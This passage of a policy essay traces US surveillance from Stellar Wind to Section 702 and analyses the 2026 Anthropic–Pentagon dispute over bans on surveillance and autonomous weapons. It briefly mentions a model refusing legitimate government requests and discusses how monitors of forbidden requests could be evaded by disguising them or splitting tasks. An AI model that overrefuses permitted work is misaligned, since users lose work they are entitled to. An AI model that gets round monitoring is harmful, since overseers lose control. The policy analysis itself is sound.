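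Congress then loosened the rules with the Protect America Act of August 2007, which temporarily let the government intercept the communications of people it reasonably believed to be abroad without a court order for each one. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced it with a longer-lasting power, Section 702, which covered only foreigners abroad. The new law gave the government broader authority over international communications than Bush had claimed for the wiretapping he admitted to in 2005.

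The 2008 Act also protected the companies from about 40 lawsuits, including one against AT&T that relied on Klein's evidence. Judges had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance, correct or not, that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. A federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

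Supporters of this retroactive immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith in an emergency and could not have checked a secret legal opinion. They also had a fair point that lawsuits might make companies hesitate in the next emergency, but hesitation had been one of the few checks on Stellar Wind. Fear of lawsuits kept Company F out of the program and led Company C to demand a written order from the attorney general in 2003. After 2008, a company that cooperated could reasonably expect Congress to protect it from lawsuits.

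### PRISM and Yahoo's challenge

PRISM is the NSA's name for collecting communications from internet companies under Section 702. Microsoft came first, in 2007, under the temporary law, and Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple followed. It works like this:

1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court their rules for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching the results. The court reviews the rules but not the individual targets.
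2. An NSA analyst picks a foreigner believed to be abroad and an identifier such as an email address.
3. The government orders the company to hand over messages to and from that address, and the FBI passes them to the NSA.
4. The NSA stores the messages and shares some of them with the CIA and the FBI.
5. Analysts search the stored messages. If the target wrote to an American, that exchange is there too, and the FBI can find it by searching for the American's name, usually without a warrant.

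Separate "upstream" collection takes messages from the cables themselves, with the telephone companies' help.

Unlike Stellar Wind, PRISM was compulsory. Yahoo refused its first order in 2007 and argued in the secret court that the searches violated the Fourth Amendment. The government showed the judges material that Yahoo's lawyers could not see. Yahoo lost in April 2008, and the government then asked for fines of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have exceeded $25 million in the first four weeks. Yahoo complied in May and lost its appeal in August. It could not tell its customers about the case, and the public did not learn that Yahoo had brought it until 2013.

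Yahoo's case is much better evidence than Qwest's that refusal can be costly. It also shows that a company could get a hearing, which had not been possible under Stellar Wind. But a secret hearing does little to inform voters, and when Congress passed Section 702 that summer, most members did not know that a major company was fighting the law that Section 702 replaced.

### After Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of classified documents. One was a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The law allowed the government to demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the surveillance court had secretly accepted that nearly everyone's call records could qualify. In May 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that interpretation. A month later the USA Freedom Act ended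 bulk collection under that law and left the records with the companies, which had to search them for specific numbers when the surveillance court approved. The act also provided for the release of important court opinions and let outside lawyers argue against the government in some cases.

Technology companies sued for permission to publish how many secret demands they received, and a 2014 settlement let them publish ranges in their transparency reports. After leaked documents showed that the NSA and its British partner had tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, both companies encrypted those links. Apple redesigned the iPhone so that Apple itself could not unlock the data on it.

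Encryption was probably the most durable of these changes because it does not depend on the government's good faith. A company without the key can't hand over readable messages, however a lawyer interprets the law. A developer that has put a copy of its model on a classified network has no comparable protection.

### What the surveillance achieved

Evidence that Stellar Wind stopped attacks is weak. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, said the programme would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers. But the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version* records that a fuller account came out only after The New York Times sued. That account included an FBI study, which found that only 1.2 percent of the programme's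 tips between 2001 and 2004 had made a significant contribution.

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The narrower program that replaced it cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation before the NSA shut it down in 2019.

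Following known suspects under Section 702 produced better results than collecting everyone's records, which produced very few. The same board found about 30 cases in which Section 702 surveillance first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. In 2009 it picked up an email from Najibullah Zazi to an al-Qaeda contact about making explosives, and the FBI stopped his plan to bomb the New York subway. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). That figure measures how much officials use the program, not what they would miss without it.

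The FBI also misused data collected under Section 702. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed about 278,000 improper searches over several years. The targets included people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for Americans fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to 5,500 in 2024. Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the search numbers show, partly because the FBI had been using a filtering tool whose searches it did not count.

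### Section 702 in late 2026

The 2024 law also let the government compel many more businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. It was due to expire in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) describes an extension to June 12, which the House passed 261 to 111. The surveillance court's latest opinion, from March 17, was still classified during that debate, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

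On June 11 the House failed to extend the law again, and it lapsed for the first time since 2008 (EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026)). Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

Collection has continued despite the lapse of Section 702. The surveillance court had already approved another year of it, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders to companies stay in force until they expire. The court reached a similar conclusion in 2008 about orders under the Protect America Act. A company that refuses to comply can still be held in contempt of court. The report also describes a letter in which two Republican committee chairs asked the administration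 to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap, which would mean the president authorising surveillance that Congress had declined to renew.

The current approval ends on March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress arrived in January, perhaps through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden wants major reforms first, and reformers have long sought a warrant requirement. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* cites a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 district court ruling that support requiring a warrant for searches about Americans, but the surveillance court disagrees. The Center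 for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants permanent renewal, calling Section 702 the country's most valuable tool against terrorism and hostile cyber activity.

### Did the system correct itself?

Defenders of the intelligence agencies say oversight worked. Senior officials threatened to resign, judges ruled against the government, Congress ended bulk collection of phone records, and the FBI cut its searches. The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse of Stellar Wind. Abuse on the scale feared by critics of equipping governments with frontier AI did not happen, even though the government had the means for some of it.

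But the corrections were slow, and most required a leak. Stellar Wind ran for four years before the public heard of it, and the bulk collection of phone records lasted almost fourteen years. Selected members of Congress and the surveillance court's chief judge knew about Stellar Wind early on but did not stop it. When the courts and Congress did act, they often legalized the collection instead of ending it.

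An agency's promise to obey the law is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A developer that lets an agency use its model for anything lawful may never see the legal opinion that defines what is lawful, and the agency may not need a new opinion for some kinds of surveillance, such as analysing data bought from private companies.

Leaks would also be less likely if AI agents replaced most of the staff, as in the tax audit example. By June 2002 more than 500 people knew about Stellar Wind, and by 2007 the NSA had cleared over 3,000 people for the program, including the analysts who traced contacts and the managers who approved targets.

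## Bans on domestic surveillance in developers' government terms, and the pressure on them

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets a government use a model for anything the law permits. Accepting it would have required the kind of trust that the government had asked of telephone companies in 2001. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had formally declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute bears directly on premise 5 because it shows how an executive branch that already had frontier AI reacted when a supplier held to its limits.

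### What the law already allows

Anthropic's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans. They also banned fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei defended the weapons ban mainly by arguing that today's models are too unreliable, and he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, however good the models became.

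Even with the Constitution's protections, a government's promise to obey the law may not be enough to protect Americans from surveillance, because it can learn a great deal about them legally. Phone apps and advertisers record where people go, what they read online and whom they associate with, and data brokers sell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get someone's long-term location history from a phone company. Some agencies argue that this ruling does not cover records that anyone can buy.

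The Electronic Frontier Foundation gives examples of such purchases. Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising business, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a tool that maps millions of devices from purchased phone records. The office that coordinates the intelligence agencies has proposed a central marketplace where they could all buy data. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* points out that foreign governments can buy records about Americans too.

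Until recently, a shortage of staff limited what an agency could do with all this data. Location records often come with a device number instead of a name, but a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday is easy to match to its owner. If an analyst needed one working day to make that match and add the person's browsing and contacts, profiling a million people would take about 4,000 analysts working for a year. A model could work on thousands of people at once. Windows on Theory cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues in which language models identified people in anonymous, unstructured data on a large scale.

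Amodei objected that AI can combine individually harmless records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". An agency could build that picture from legally bought records and still comply with an "all lawful uses" clause.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklisting

The Pentagon had accepted both bans since it began using Claude. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, it told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract. By late February, Anthropic was the only one of the four developers not supplying a new internal military network, Fortune (2026) reported.

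Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

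Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. He also pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. Agencies obeyed within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts had helped Anthropic build its safety classifier for nuclear weapons questions, sent the company stop-work orders.

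Hegseth formalized the designation in a letter dated March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified it in a four-page memo. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and again as the company became more hostile in the press. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

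A day later, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That was far narrower than what Hegseth had announced.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon had serious arguments, the first being that nobody elects a supplier's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* quotes the lawyer Joel Thayer, who argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". People who like Anthropic's limits should take this seriously, because another supplier with different politics might forbid its model to help defend Taiwan.

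The bans also raised a practical worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. An officer facing incoming missiles would not have time to make that call. Models also sometimes refuse legitimate requests, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

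Anthropic agreed with part of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A general rule known to both sides in advance interferes with commanders much less than a veto over each operation would. The surveillance ban in particular has little to do with combat, because missile defense, for example, doesn't require profiles of large numbers of Americans.

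The contract terms also could not have made Claude stop working in the middle of an operation, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude's training could lead it to refuse mid-operation, but the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The Pentagon's argument about elected officials supports its right to buy from another supplier, which nobody disputed. It doesn't justify making a company that produces aircraft parts stop using Claude to write its marketing.

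### The courts disagree

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and on March 9 the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's and Hegseth's orders on March 26, four weeks after they announced them. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her as writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

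Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words and conduct, which she found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The Pentagon had kept negotiating with a supplier it called an unacceptable threat, and by April the White House was discussing how the government might use Mythos.

The judge's ruling protects a supplier's right to criticise the government more clearly than its right to limit how others use its technology. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that the judge did not decide whether setting such limits counts as protected speech.

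The other challenge, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused to suspend the designation on April 8. The judges weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

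The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges Katsas and Rao, in the majority, rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

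Lin had struck down the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the appeals court's decision kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later a group that included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases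 since 2018.

If Lin is right, the executive punished a supplier for speaking out, and a court undid much of the punishment within a month. The executive acted lawfully if Katsas is right, and a defense secretary may exclude a supplier whose limits are stricter than the law. Neither view is reassuring for a developer that plans to insist on limits. I think Lin's account fits the facts better based on Michael's email alone, because people who fear that a supplier will sabotage them don't usually hurry to sign a contract with it.

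Neither court found that the Pentagon had used Claude to spy on Americans or planned to, so the episode is evidence of how this administration treats limits, but not of the abuse those limits were meant to prevent. The motive is also clearer than in the Qwest case, because this time officials announced the punishment themselves.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said the Pentagon should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and asked officials to offer every developer the same terms.

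The contract language that OpenAI published the next day dealt with surveillance mostly by citing existing laws and did not mention purchased data. Users and employees protested. A second EFF article cites early reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300 percent. Altman conceded that the first agreement had been "opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2 OpenAI announced stronger wording. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

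| Terms | Limit on surveillance | Purchased data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the blacklisting | No mass surveillance of Americans | Amodei's main example of what the ban should prevent |
| OpenAI, February 28 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons | Forbidden for "deliberate" tracking or monitoring |

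The new wording is an improvement, but critics distrust the terms "intentionally" and "deliberate." EFF calls them weasel words, because the government has long said that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally while watching foreigners, as it does under Section 702. Tech Policy Press asks how the wording applies to Americans whose records are in large datasets. For example, the Pentagon might buy location data on five million phones, a million of them belonging to Americans, to look for foreign spies near its bases. OpenAI might consider that a breach, while the Pentagon could answer that it was deliberately tracking only the spies.

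Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* adds that the government has previously stretched "technically legal" to cover sweeping surveillance. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance laws as they stand now, so a later change could not loosen the limits. That would help if Congress weakened the law, but agencies can already legally buy the data.

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who imagined the AI-run tax agency, gave the best defence of the deal. Writing in a personal capacity, he argued that people were paying too much attention to the legal wording. He valued the contract as a shared understanding of what the models would and would not do, and expected OpenAI's safeguards and on-site engineers to provide the protection. He wrote that those safeguards need not be perfect because mass surveillance takes many requests. If a monitor had an independent 1%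 chance of catching each forbidden request, the chance that 1,000 would all get through would be about one in 23,000.

This is a good point, and it gives OpenAI's arrangement an advantage over Anthropic's, under which the developer could see nothing. But if officials made every request look like ordinary foreign intelligence work, the monitor might miss all 1,000 for the same reason. OpenAI would also have to act on what it caught, and its stated remedy is to end the contract. Barak himself thought it too soon to "declare victory".

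OpenAI's staff also said that the Pentagon did not want to do what Anthropic feared. Transformer quotes Barak as saying that the Pentagon had not asked for help analysing bulk data on Americans, and Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, as saying that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do such analysis. If Mulligan is right, Anthropic's surveillance ban would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it could lawfully do. If Amodei is right that such analysis is legal, the Pentagon agreed to a limit with OpenAI that goes beyond the law, days after blacklisting Anthropic, which had asked for one. Either way, the wording of the surveillance ban can't fully explain the blacklisting. The weapons ban, the public quarrel and the question of who decides must account for much of it.

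### Is a careful supplier better than a careless one?

Developers often defend their government work by saying that the state will get frontier AI from somebody, so it should come from a company that cares about the risks. The events of 2026 support the first part of this argument. OpenAI replaced Anthropic on the same day, at least on paper. Google and xAI also have contracts for classified networks. By September most of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without frontier AI for long.

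That speed weakens the rest of the defence. If a customer can escape a limit by changing suppliers, the limit prevents only what the customer doesn't much want to do. It may usefully stop a careless analyst or an overeager project manager, but it would not stop a president determined to profile his opponents, which is the case that matters for premise 5.

A supplier with a far better model than its rivals would be harder to replace and could bargain for more. But Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might try to compel such a supplier rather than bargain with it. Anthropic seems to have had a model valuable enough for the Pentagon to consider this, but too little leverage to get its terms.

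Anthropic's refusal changed the public discussion of contract terms. Barak noted that Anthropic's earlier Pentagon contract had attracted relatively little attention. After the public dispute, OpenAI added a clause on purchased data within three days of announcing its deal, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. None of this would have happened if Anthropic had quietly accepted the clause. It probably would not have happened if Anthropic had never supplied the Pentagon either, because it would have had nothing to refuse. The strongest argument for a careful supplier may therefore be that it can refuse publicly, which the telephone companies in Stellar Wind could not easily do.

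Anthropic's refusal hurt its business, however. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and it feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared the same treatment. A supplier that notices a breach next year will know what happened to Anthropic, and its managers will have a strong reason to settle the matter privately or ignore it.

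Competition also makes developers less careful before any crisis comes. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions when it refused to drop the last two. Techdirt quotes a partial transcript, obtained by CNBC, in which Altman told OpenAI's staff that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Anthropic took much the same position on individual operations. The two companies disagreed about a few categories of use and how to restrict them, and both left the rest to the Pentagon.

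### Whom the bans protect

Both companies wrote their surveillance bans to protect Americans. OpenAI's wording covers "U.S. persons and nationals", and in American surveillance law a US person is, roughly, a citizen or permanent resident, so the ban does not cover a foreign student in Boston. The Pentagon could use either company's model to profile the whole population of Germany or Brazil without breaking its ban. Amodei says Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and he sets no limit on its scale. Barak admits that OpenAI's terms do not rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries, though he thinks the exclusion of the NSA makes this less worrying for now.

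One reason for the difference is that a government can arrest, audit and prosecute its own residents, so surveillance of them does the most to help an executive escape domestic checks. If the only concern were a seizure of power in Washington, a ban on surveilling Americans would protect the right people.

The developers argue on behalf of democracies in general, and Amodei's entente strategy would make many countries depend on American models, but these bans do not protect a French voter from the American government. The voter is protected from the French government only if a developer writes a separate ban for France. Two allied intelligence services could also profile each other's citizens and exchange the results without either using a model on its own people.

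EFF objects more broadly that Americans' privacy now depends on contract negotiations between technology companies and the government. It welcomes Anthropic's stand but thinks rights should not depend on a chief executive's conscience, particularly since neither side has a good record on civil liberties. Amodei agrees, at least about purchased data, and told an interviewer, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job." TechRadar quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that people should not have to rely on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

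Congress came close to acting in 2024, when the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get, but the Senate did not take it up. Officials might find ways around such a law, as they did after 2001, but they could not avoid it by changing suppliers. The bill would also have covered the FBI and the immigration authorities, which neither company's Pentagon terms cover.

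## What happens to the systems when a government changes character

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's surveillance and weapons bans under President Joe Biden and for the first eight months of Donald Trump's second term, but it blacklisted the company six months later. A developer that trusts today's government also takes the risk that its officials may want something different next year, that voters may elect a different government, or that a future leader may stop holding free elections.

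### What stays behind

| What remains after delivery | Who could withdraw it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Installed models | The agency that runs them, or a court or legislature it obeys | Officials delete the copies |
| Tools and data built around the models | The agency and its contractors, or a legislature | They dismantle the software and erase the data |
| Trained staff | The executive, or the staff themselves | Managers reassign them, or they resign |
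| Budgets | The legislature | It refuses to renew the money |
| Legal precedents | Higher courts or the legislature | Judges overturn a ruling, or lawmakers change the statute |

A developer acting alone can recall its own engineers and stop supplying new models, but it can't take back what it has already delivered.

A government can remove a supplier's model. On March 5, 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The work continued with other suppliers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California records that one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to serve a Food and Drug Administration contract. Even if a developer could delete its model from a surveillance programme, officials could replace it and keep the data.

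In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" when he excluded Anthropic. Every later defense secretary can rely on that ruling unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the result. That includes a secretary who wants to punish a supplier for refusing to help with something much worse.

### What a developer can change on a classified network

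Anthropic can't alter or shut off a copy of Claude on a classified network. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court, adds that the company's engineers could work on a deployed copy only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision.

On March 17, Under Secretary Emil Michael told the San Francisco court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. The government then dropped that argument. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk that a future version might arrive with sabotage built in.

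After delivery, a model keeps the behavior Anthropic trained into it. If Claude has learned to refuse to draw up lists of a president's opponents, the installed copy will still tend to refuse under the next president. But officials can split the task into harmless-looking pieces or choose a more obedient model. If they can get at Claude's files, they may also be able to retrain it, as people do with open-weight models.

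A remote off switch would give stronger protection, but no careful defence ministry would accept one controlled by a supplier, because a company that could stop a president from spying on his opponents could also stop a lawful wartime operation. Amodei's proposal to give a court or legal panel the switch for autonomous weapons avoids that problem. It would work only while the judges were independent and the people running the weapons obeyed them, so lawmakers would have to set it up before a government changed character.

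### Do updates give the supplier leverage?

Models become outdated quickly. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today". A government that wants the best AI therefore has to keep getting new models from a supplier, which can refuse to provide them.

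Withholding model updates from a backsliding government would weaken its defence against foreign enemies sooner than its control at home. An army facing a strong rival badly needs updates if Amodei is right that a three-year lag could be decisive. A government watching its own citizens needs them much less, because matching faces to names or sorting a million private messages doesn't get harder when someone else has a better model. Citizens might use newer AI to hide, but most would not.

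Competitors also limit a supplier's bargaining power, as Anthropic found. Refusing to supply the government would seriously constrain it only if every leading developer joined the refusal. Even then, the government could use an open-weight model some months behind the best, or try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act.

Suppliers may not want to use this leverage anyway. During the dispute, Anthropic promised to avoid any disruption to military operations and to keep its models available "for as long as required". Hegseth ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months while calling it a security risk. Anthropic's promise made sense for a supplier trying to prove itself reliable, but a company that has made such a promise can't easily threaten to cut off service.

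### How often do democracies break down?

If a democracy has a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, the chance that it does so within 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If a developer supplies ten such states and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one breaks down in that time is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

Countries' risks of democratic breakdown are probably not independent. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, lists Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Norway as democracies that ended when Nazi Germany invaded them in 1940. Economic shocks cross borders too. In one of Treisman's models, each extra percentage point of growth is associated with about an 8 percent lower risk of breakdown. At that rate, a worldwide recession that cut growth by six percentage points would raise every country's risk by about 65 percent at once.

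Linked risks make it less likely that at least one of the ten states breaks down, but more likely that several break down together. If either all ten broke down or none did, the chance of any breakdown would be only 18 percent, but it would include every member of the coalition.

The 1 percent is a round number, and the historical evidence suggests a much lower risk for the United States. Treisman estimates each country's risk from features such as its income, growth, years as a democracy and past breakdowns. Good Authority, a political science site, gives yearly estimates of this kind for the United States. They reach almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century but fall below 1 in 3,000 by 2016, and no democracy with an estimate that low has failed. At 1 in 3,000 a year, the risk of failure over 20 years is about 0.7 percent for one state and 6 percent for at least one of ten.

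A coalition's risk depends heavily on its weakest member. If nine states each have a 1 in 3,000 yearly risk of breakdown, the chance of at least one breakdown in 20 years is 6 percent. Adding a tenth state with a yearly risk of 1 percent raises that chance to 23 percent. This matters for the entente strategy because Amodei hopes to bring in countries that are "less naturally aligned" with democratic values.

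Political scientists disagree about how much to trust the low figures. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, examines breakdowns between 1920 and 2019 and concludes that rich democracies are very likely to last, with a few exceptions such as Turkey. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), in the same journal, argues that older, more historical theories would have highlighted the danger of backsliding in the United States. The 2016 estimate also predates the sharp fall in American democracy scores in 2025.

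A low estimate of risk is little reassurance. Good Authority puts Germany's risk in 1932 at 78 times the American figure, or at most 2.6 percent for the year, but Hitler took power the following January.

The way democracies end also matters to a supplier, because a leader who ends democracy from office doesn't have to seize an AI system. His government already has the passwords, the contracts and the trained staff. Treisman attributes 49 percent of breakdowns in the Polity dataset, which goes back to the early 1800s, to such leaders and 44 percent to coups. In Freedom House's data, which start in 1972, such leaders account for 76 percent.

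### Iran, Afghanistan and the 1940 census

The Shah of Iran, an autocrat and American ally, ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States, and 79 had arrived before the 1979 revolution. Washington then cut off spare parts, and the American technicians went home. The embargo grounded much of the fleet, but Iranian crews still flew F-14s against Iraq in the 1980s, taking parts from grounded aircraft, buying others on the black market and learning to make some themselves. The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, and the Pentagon later shredded many of them to keep the parts from Iran, which still had some F-14s in service.

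An AI model is harder to disable with an embargo because it has no parts that wear out, and anyone who holds the files can copy them. The chips it runs on eventually fail, so an embargo on chips would resemble the embargo on F-14 parts. It might take years to have much effect.

American forces in Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from large numbers of Afghans, including people who worked for them, and helped the Afghan government build its own databases. One payroll system held roughly half a million records on soldiers and police. When the government collapsed in August 2021, the Taliban inherited information by taking over its ministries and seizing some of the handheld devices that American troops had used to identify people. Nobody has established how widely the Taliban used them to find former enemies.

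The US military's central biometric database was in the United States, so the Taliban did not get it. But the biometric devices were poorly protected. German security researchers later bought used ones online and found that one still held records on 2,632 people. Similarly, a developer that runs its model in its own cloud can cut off a foreign customer, but it loses that ability once it installs a copy on the customer's machines.

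The third case is the most troubling for premise 5, because the country remained a democracy. Americans answered the 1940 census under a legal promise of confidentiality. Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau was producing counts of Japanese Americans by area, and the army used detailed counts to plan their removal from the West Coast. In March 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality rule. The government imprisoned about 120,000 people, most of them citizens. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that in 1943 the bureau also gave the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

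The breakdown rates would not include this as a failure. Franklin Roosevelt was president both when census takers collected the data and when the army used it. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944, though Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon". The court did not disown the decision until 2018.

These cases illustrate different dangers, and none involved AI. Together they suggest that a supplier should ask both what a hostile successor could do with the system and what the present government might do with it in an emergency. The census bureau needed clerks and punch-card machines to find out where a minority lived, whereas a model with access to purchased location data could find the names and homes of people in almost any group.

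### Could a backslid government stay in power for good?

The worst possibility is lock-in, in which a government uses AI to make its own removal impossible. Past autocracies have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire, officials changed sides or protesters organised faster than the police could arrest them. A ruler with AI surveillance and the obedient drone army that Amodei fears would be much safer from all three.

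Even a small yearly risk of democratic breakdown would be serious if breakdown were permanent. Suppose each democracy has a 1 percent chance of becoming an autocracy each year, and those that do have a 10 percent chance each year of recovering. In the long run, about 9 percent of these countries would be autocracies at any time. If recovery were impossible, about 63 percent would be autocracies after a century, and the share would keep rising.

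The usual reply is that most backsliding so far has been partial, and countries have reversed some of it. Treisman notes that by V-Dem's measure the share of countries that were democracies fell only from 56 percent in 2010 to 52 percent in 2020. In 2023 Polish voters removed a party that had spent eight years weakening the courts, although its successors have struggled to undo the damage. South Korea removed the president who had declared martial law, and Americans voted against their president's party in November 2026.

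This record is good evidence that a declining democracy can recover, but it is less reassuring than it seems. More than half of the democracies on V-Dem's latest list of declining countries have already stopped being democracies. The recoveries also depended on people whom AI might replace, such as the officials who counted votes and the soldiers who hesitated in Seoul.

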